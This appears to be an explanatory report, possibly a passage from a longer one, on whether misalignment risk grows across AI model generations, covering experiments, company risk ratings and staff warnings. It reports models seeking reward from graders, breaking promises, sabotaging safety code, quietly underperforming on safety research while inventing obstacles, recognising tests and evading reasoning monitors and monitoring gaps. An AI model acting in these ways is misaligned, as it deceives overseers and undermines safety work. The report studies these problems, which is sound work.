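The newer model looks less than half as dangerous as the older one with one attempt, but more dangerous with ten independent attempts, because repeated attempts overcome most of the better safeguard's protection while the gain in ability remains. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban an account long before the tenth, so these comparisons don't estimate real risk. They show that the same test results can make the newer model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of attempts assumed. If Zero Energy replaced Irregular's scenarios, Astra would look more dangerous even with one attempt, because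 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy.

### The lag of open-weight models

Safeguards also protect a model only if its developer maintains them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its developer can't monitor its use or fix weaknesses later. Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The institute cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July the institute and its American counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

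The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how many attacks even excellent safeguards can prevent. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability that people would use for ten attacks a month, and its safeguards block 90% of them. When an open-weight model catches up, the attackers all switch to it. With a lag of 8 months, the middle of the 2025 range, the safeguards prevent 72 of the 240 attacks over two years, or 30%. With a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the newer range, they prevent about 50, or 21%. Even perfect safeguards would then prevent only 55, or 23%, so improving the safeguards could not make up for the shorter lag.

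Delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it. Suppose defenders in the same example, with the 5.5-month lag, fix enough weaknesses during the delay to halve the damage from each later attack. The original safeguards then prevent about 34% of the total damage instead of 21%, because most of the attacks that still happen come after the repairs.

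A safeguard that is part of the model itself could last longer. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 the institute found that this worked well for open-weight protein models without removing much else, but that users might undo it with further training.

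## Experiments on training, and on whether tests still work

Comparisons of released models can show that behaviour changed but not why, because developers change many things between models. A newer model that breaks fewer rules may be better aligned, or it may only have learned what testers look for and still break rules when nobody is checking. Researchers try to find out which by varying one part of the training or tracking a single model through it.

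### Models that side with the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each of the model's attempts. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second approach reward-seeking. The two approaches produce identical behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

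The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models), told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. Both copies then wrote code, and the more closely their style followed the preference their documents gave the grader, the more reward-seeking the model was. The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because when they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

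To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method found the right target in most cases. It failed with the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on only some of the tests. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

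Another experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then received a task it could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
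| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern. The difference between the columns is more informative than either rate, because the documents also drew attention to honesty, which probably reduced promise-breaking in general.

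These rates are for o3 without the safety training that the public version had, so they show what that training has to correct. If developers use more reinforcement learning in each generation and reward-seeking grows with it, safety training will have more to correct each time. It may also work less well, since a reward-seeking model could learn from it only what safety graders like. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this from an earlier experiment, in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

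The evidence still comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents and training extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model would therefore be hard to interpret.

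### Why reinforcement learning can spread a trait

A trait can become more common in training even though nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait, $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and $\Delta T$ is the resulting change in the trait's average level. If 20% of answers flatter the user and one training step makes those answers 10% more likely, the level rises to 22%.

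Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a user's hint. Training rewarded only correct answers. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. But researchers can use the equation to calculate a trait's spread only after measuring how the trait and the reinforcement vary together, so they can't use it to predict which traits will benefit.

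Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a separate framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many kinds of training task.

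A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a narrow habit that works only there or through reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Each narrow habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and every round of training multiplies the weight of whatever works by 1.1. After 100 rounds in one environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments, each habit grows for only ten rounds while reward-seeking grows for all 100 and ends up about five times as common as any one habit.

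This result holds only if reinforcement in one environment carries over to the others and reward-seeking exists at the start. It also leaves out the competing behaviour of doing what the user actually wants, which works across environments too, so variety should also favour it. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where graders reward something other than what users want, so the quality of the graders matters at least as much as the variety of the tasks.

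*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, found a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training must be for that reasoning to become dominant, but enough diversity can make up for a very low starting level. The research group Geodesic used another toy model to study how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the outcome, including cases where training further reinforces whatever is already common. If real training works this way, developers could prevent some problems with little effort by shaping the model before reinforcement learning begins.

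### A remedy for the side effects of cheating

Safety researchers have also found a cause of misalignment and a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as reasoning about malicious goals and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

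Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The more surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but it was no longer defying its instructions by doing so, and misaligned behaviour in other situations fell by 75–90%. Anthropic adopted the technique for its own models.

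Later work supports the explanation of the problem more clearly than the proposed fix. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On a measure of how far coding style followed the grader, gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points and Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the particular cheats, so the models had apparently learned something broader than those cheats. But Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as only a partial fix, citing a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies could hide misalignment until something in the context triggered it.

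The evidence from released models is also mixed. Anthropic's broad alignment scores mostly improved after 2025, as one would expect if the remedy worked, although the company changed much else in its training. But models still cheated. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. According to system card findings collected by Højmark and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, and Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell, so the representation was helping it score.

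### Poor work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a different problem in GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research, without saying that it was holding back. To check, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and changed how it described their purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10% when they were described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

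Because the tasks were matched, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which weren't always unreasonable. Some safety research involves work that looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that others can study how to catch it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. When a model refuses openly, researchers can explain the reason for the task or give it to someone else. If the model accepts the task and deliberately does it badly, they may conclude that their research idea was at fault.

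So the concealment does more harm than the objection. Safety researchers who get poor results may give up on a method that works. The shortfall could also slow safety learning relative to capability growth. If AI did half of a developer's safety research and half of its capabilities research, a drop from 16 to 10 would cut safety research output by almost a fifth and leave capabilities research unaffected. That is an upper limit for a gap of this size, since not all safety work would raise the same doubts.

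The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so it is hard to say whether the next generation will have the same problem. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A developer who checked only for such violations would have missed the model's poor work on safety research.

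### Models that recognise the test

A test can also lose its meaning while the test itself stays the same. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model misbehaves at rate $u$ in ordinary use, recognises a test with chance $a$, and always behaves well when it does, then the test shows a rate of

$$u(1 - a)$$

An older model might misbehave 2% of the time and recognise 20% of tests, while a newer one misbehaves 3% of the time and recognises 70%. If both behave well whenever they recognise a test, the measured rate falls from 1.6% to 0.9%, although the real rate has risen by half. If both models recognised 70% of tests, the measured rates would still be too low, but they would correctly show an increase. Comparisons across generations are therefore most misleading when the share of tests that models recognise changes from one generation to the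 next.

Larger models are probably better at recognising when they are being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that this evaluation awareness increases predictably with size among open-weight models. How much it distorts test results is less certain, because a model that recognises a test may behave the same anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, still rarely resorted to blackmail when researchers suppressed its signs of recognising the test.

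Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, finds "metagaming" more useful to study than evaluation awareness, which is a narrower idea, and says it arises in frontier training runs. A model can change its behaviour because it expects someone to score its work, even if it doesn't suspect a safety test. This is why Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, when a prompt said the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user. The researchers are unsure whether their method will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs.

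Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a related weakness. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade the monitor, so it shows ability more than inclination. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of good behavior for Astra than it was for a model that couldn't evade the monitor. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the poor work on safety research. In Astra's system card, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its written reasoning.

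Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading. The organisation's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) had already moved testing of current models below research on how training shapes behaviour, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". That seems right about tests on their own. But the toy models above can't predict the next generation either until someone checks them against real training runs, and tests provide the data for those checks.

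### Scores that stop meaning what they did

Benchmarks saturate when models reach the end of the scale. In tests of dangerous abilities, this hides further gains, as happened when models completed most of METR's original tasks. In tests of misconduct, saturation can hide a change in either direction. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a misconduct test that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

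This is a large improvement, and it looks like learning from an incident within a single generation. But a later model can't score below 0%, so the test can measure little further progress. It also can't show whether Astra learned to respect limits in general or only in situations like this one.

Developers can make a test less reliable by using it to choose between models. If ten versions of a model all misbehave in 5% of situations, and a developer tries each on 200 scenarios and releases the one that misbehaves least, that version will score about 2.8% on average. It is no safer than the others, and would score around 5% on a fresh set of scenarios. Training a model directly on the test, or on similar situations, can produce a larger gap between its score and its actual rate of misbehavior. In either case, if the developer used the test less when building the previous model, the new model's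 score is a less reliable measure of its safety than the previous model's score was.

Some safety benchmarks have never measured safety separately from general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both the models' general capability and the amount of computing used to train them. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Nearly every new generation will look safer on such a benchmark, even if its developer has learned nothing about safety.

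The improvement can be real even though it correlates with capability. A model that misunderstands fewer instructions causes fewer accidents of that kind. But greater capability also raises the damage from the failures that remain, and the benchmark measures only the benefit. Measures that don't simply follow capability are better evidence of safety learning. One example is jailbreak resistance, which the AI Security Institute found depends little on capability.

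Tests can improve as well as decay. AI auditors, which interview a model to find hidden problems, often create unrealistic situations and largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist auditing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit better. They planted secret behaviours in the models it investigated, so they knew what a good audit should find.

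In their first attempts, the auditor developed the kind of problem it was supposed to detect. It learned to make up alarming findings when these were rewarded, and when the reward was for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of audits, and included models with no planted behaviour so that false alarms would lower the auditor's reward. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised a false alarm. It also did well on harder models, whose hidden behaviours came from training instead of a prompt. In both cases, though, people had planted the behaviour deliberately, and a problem that arises by itself in a frontier model may be harder to find.

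## Risk ratings, staff warnings and expert surveys

Tests and training experiments each measure part of the hazard, so someone has to judge the overall risk. Anthropic is the only developer that has published a series of these judgements, rating the misalignment risk of successive models. Its rating has risen twice in just over a year and has not fallen.

### Anthropic's ratings since October 2025

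| Date | Main models assessed | Rating of misalignment risk | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Probably no consistent dangerous goals, and too little skill to carry out complex sabotage unseen |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | No sign of coherent dangerous goals, and deception too weak to invalidate the evidence |
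| 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Greater capability and more autonomous use, with some harmful shortcuts on difficult tasks |
| 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | Capability and alignment similar to Mythos Preview |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview | No new worrying traits compared with Fable 5, and no more capable overall |
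| 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low | The same uncertainty |
| 9 November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low | No change of rating, although the model was moderately more capable |

The first rating comes from the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues. Anthropic also wrote a separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. This meant Anthropic did not have to decide, on subjective evidence, whether each new model was capable enough to need one. Smaller models followed the same pattern. In June, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

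These ratings concern what Anthropic calls sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as by altering the results of safety research. They don't directly describe the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The cases that worry the company most would make a global catastrophe at least one and a half times as likely, for example by raising a 10% chance to 15%. A model could do serious harm of this kind without anything visibly going wrong while it was in use, and a later generation would then carry the extra risk.

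The scope also narrowed between the two reports. February's definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but April's excluded "honest mistakes". The number of routes to harm covered fell from eight to six because Mythos Preview wasn't on general release. The rise in April's rating is more convincing because Anthropic was counting fewer kinds of harm.

The executive summary of the June card first gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed assessment gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, but seven weeks later "low" became the official rating for Mythos 5, even though the model hadn't changed. The August report also covered Model 2, but Anthropic attributed the new rating to the incidents and not to that model. The series of ratings therefore reflects how much Anthropic knew at each date as well as differences between models.

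### How much a verbal rating can hide

People outside Anthropic can't convert its "low" risk rating into a probability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August document, Mowshowitz finds no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he would be inclined to choose "medium".

Anthropic does give numbers for one threat, new biological weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. It puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Ten such groups would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range that Mowshowitz reports. He thinks several of the inputs are too low.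 Even if they are right, the hazard could rise tenfold between generations and stay within the range, because the top is 400 times the bottom.

A rating can also be wrong from the start. In the chemical and biological weapons section of its August report, Anthropic retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed there that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' chats. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so the gap already existed at the time of the February assessment. Part of the apparent rise in risk between February and August was therefore risk that Anthropic had missed earlier.

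The other August ratings also rose or stayed about the same. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low", with less confidence. In February it rated biological risk "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for new ones. In August it summed up biological risk as low but not negligible.

### How the August report adds up the risk

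In August, Anthropic set out its reasoning on misalignment as a sum. It divides misalignment into kinds and multiplies three factors for each:

$$R = \sum_i P_i \times D_i \times u_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the chance that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $D_i$ is the expected harm if it does and nobody intervenes, and $u_i$ is the share of that harm that monitoring and other protections fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition and useful only as far as someone can measure its terms.

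Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs and should therefore show up in training or testing. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
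| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low for chance and harm combined | | Low |

The first row covers conduct such as getting around a restriction to finish a job. This happens, but Anthropic sees little danger of catastrophe in it at present. Anthropic is less sure that it could contain the harm from the problem in the second row, and relies on that problem being very unlikely to exist.

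The total also includes the risk of harm by routes outside the eight on Anthropic's list, and the risk of misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for example by planting bad training data. Anthropic rates both as low. Mowshowitz points out that these two ratings alone rule out a total of "very low", because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

He also doubts that ruling out eight listed routes is much evidence about the rest. He argues that developers are best prepared for the routes they listed because they have thought hardest about them.

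### Why so much depends on hidden ability

Most of the argument depends on one premise, that current models lack strong covert capabilities. A model has such capabilities if it can deliberately defeat the oversight its developer relies on, for instance by planning or acting without leaving traces. If models can't do this, a lack of warning signs is good evidence that they have no dangerous aims, but otherwise it is poor evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false.

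A small calculation shows how much the premise matters. Suppose training has a 5% chance of producing a pervasively misaligned model. If such a model had a 90% chance of being detected, a clean record would lower the 5% to about 0.5%. If it were good at hiding and had only a 20% chance of being detected, a clean record would lower the 5% only to about 4%.

The evidence for the premise comes mainly from tests, in which models do poorly when they have to reason without writing down the steps, keep something out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only rarely. Mythos 5 was more capable overall than Mythos Preview but did worse on SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench, two tests of evading oversight. It approached the older model's results only after researchers optimised its prompts or trained it on successful attempts. Covert ability therefore didn't rise with general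 capability between these two models. But a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that skill, and Anthropic lists being wrong about covert capabilities among its concerns.

Anthropic has also weakened its best means of checking its models, which is reading their written reasoning. During reinforcement learning, technical errors repeatedly let the grader's score depend on that reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. The errors affected at least 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes they made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring. It had thought it had removed almost all the sources of the problem, but then found more.

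The argument also relies on staff catching one attempt and then stopping the rest. Anthropic thinks this is likely because a model would have to try many times to cause serious harm through internal use. One of its monitors checks a random quarter of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. If it recognised every bad action it checked, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 94% of the time.

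Repeated attempts raise the chance of detection only if the model can't tell what is monitored, because ten attempts in an unmonitored place are no more likely to be caught than one. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable monitoring. In two of Anthropic's tests, the second stage of monitoring, which is meant to remove false alarms, also discarded most of the real ones. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic most harshly for not noticing, until a retrospective review, that models had had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs.

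Anthropic raised the rating in August because it had become less sure of this argument. It reported no new finding of dangerous aims and thought its reasoning probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution. Anthropic gave the same explanation for Mythos 5.1 in September.

That is a good reason to raise a rating. In the example above, someone 95% confident that the model can't hide would put the chance of pervasive misalignment at 0.7% after a clean record. If that confidence fell to 70%, the estimate would rise to 1.6%, even if no misaligned model had appeared. The risk that matters for a decision is then higher. But the rise is weak evidence that newer models are worse than older ones, because the same doubt applies to earlier models that Anthropic cleared with the same tools.

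### Whether safe models predict safe successors

Anthropic takes reassurance from earlier models partly because their training was similar. It also argues that models up to Opus 4.6 couldn't have reliably hidden dangerous aims across so many uses, so the lack of warning signs suggests they had none.

The clean record is too short to justify a rating of "very low" on its own. Anthropic had announced 14 generations before Mythos 5.2. If each had carried an independent 19% chance of dangerous aims, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 14 had them. The rating must therefore depend mostly on the claim that the new model resembles the old ones.

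How closely Model 2 resembles Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of past technical problems at Anthropic, Model 2 solved 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, and Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that threshold.

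Anthropic stopped relying on its older automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, because Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them. For this reason, the company was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in previous reports, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A more basic objection is that models may behave well only while they are too weak to get away with behaving badly. Anthropic itself considers the possibility that a model with dangerous aims might do nothing wrong, or nothing noticeable, for months after release to avoid getting caught. It finds this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, since it would expect some intermediate failures first. Mowshowitz worries about later models. A model clever enough to see that a harmful plan would fail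 won't try it, so models' behaviour could change suddenly once a plan looks likely to work. Earlier models would give no warning, because the plan was never worth trying for them.

Experiments offer some support for Anthropic's view. Its researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this greatly limits its confidence that the result carries over.

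Continuity is therefore a reasonable argument for small upgrades such as Mythos 5. It is much weaker for large jumps, when developers most need reassurance, and Anthropic itself gave it less weight for the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Whether the work on protections has sped up

While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It thought they posed no significant danger at that level of capability, but they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In April, it concluded that it would have to speed up its work on protections. Three days after publishing its report, Anthropic edited it to clarify that its more hopeful statements about future risk applied only to failures like those it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

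Some protections improved over the next four months. Anthropic now formally reviews a model before staff use it widely, and it gave Model 2 first to parts of the company with better controls. A METR staff member attacked the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

The errors continued, though. Filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of the training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing. Anthropic still secured its models to the standard it had adopted for much weaker ones, a standard not designed to stop attacks by nation states. Mowshowitz found the mistakes no more frequent than he had expected, and gave the company credit for disclosing them.

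Anthropic hasn't published a measure of how fast its protections are improving, so outsiders can't check whether it met its own condition. The rise in the rating suggests it probably hadn't by August, at least not by enough to offset the new doubts.

### OpenAI's ratings and METR's reviews

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models only on what they could do in a few dangerous fields, including biology and hacking, and uses the ratings to decide which safeguards they need. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o and o1 as "medium" overall. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be "Critical" for hacking. The AI Security Institute later said that its own tests supported a "Critical" rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

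OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, so levels from before and after aren't strictly comparable, but the ratings have clearly risen. This is expected, because capability ratings almost always rise as models improve. They describe how much harm a failure could do, not how often the model misbehaves or how much the safeguards block. The same model could therefore be rated "Critical" by OpenAI and "low" by Anthropic.

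Both companies rate their own models, and a higher risk rating can delay a release or require expensive protections. That gives them an incentive to be lenient, although a frightening rating can also advertise how powerful a model is. Anthropic's August change went against the more obvious incentive, to be lenient, so it is more credible than another "very low" rating would have been.

Outside review should reduce the problem. For the 2025 pilot, METR and an internal team at Anthropic both saw evidence that the public didn't. Both accepted the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. The pilot concentrated on Opus 4 and, according to Anthropic (2025), drew mainly on evidence up to 20 August. The review therefore appeared more than two months after the situation it described, which is almost a whole generation when generations are about ten weeks apart.

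METR was more critical of the part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's automated tests no longer distinguished between models, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the published evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. A survey that small can miss a minority view. If one in ten staff thought the model could do the job, there would be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did.

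Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to its ability. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, the model's developer, which made it less independent. METR said a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

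The August report, the first to raise the rating to "low", had less outside review than the pilot, and no outside organisation had formally endorsed it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an external review but had not. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

People could agree on the facts and still disagree about where to draw the line. Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that the speed-up inside the company was 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Opus 5 had prompted a similar dispute in July. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's rating of "very low, but higher than for models released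 before Mythos Preview", and by August he considered "very low" misleading.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

People outside the companies have less to gain from a particular answer, but they also have less information. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked published AI researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

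Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more. In the 2022 survey they gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2060, and in the 2023 survey they moved that date to 2047. They now expected 13 fewer years to prepare, but were no more pessimistic about the result. They may have expected safety work to speed up along with capability. It is at least as likely that many gave a rough figure for a remote danger and never connected it to their answer about timing. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to respond.

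Forecasters with good records on other subjects were far less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Because the estimates differ eightfold, it is hard to use either one to detect a small change in risk from one generation of AI to the next.

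All of these surveys predate the models in Anthropic's series. They show that informed people took the total risk seriously and disagreed about its size. None asked whether the next generation would be more dangerous than the last, so they provide almost no evidence on whether risk rises or falls with each generation.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

AI company staff have the best view of the next generation of models because they already work with it. On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating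 whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Sabotage of safety research, for example, is one of the main harms in Anthropic's ratings and requires no public release. In August, Anthropic had told Axios that it regularly trained exploratory models it didn't intend to release, including Model 2.

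Even if all two dozen sources were employees, they would be a small share of the two companies' staff. Worried people probably have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so the account can't show how common the fear is. The sources may also have had other motives, such as influencing an internal argument about releases. But the companies didn't dispute in their replies that there was a problem to manage, and the account is about models that no outside survey or public test has covered.

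The employees' warning also fits the official ratings better than it seems to. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had kept its risk rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low". That rating applied to a model it was about to sell, whereas the employees were describing stronger ones. Anthropic's risk reports do cover internal models, but it planned to publish them only every three to six months, and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. A powerful internal model could therefore be in heavy use for months before a published rating covered it.

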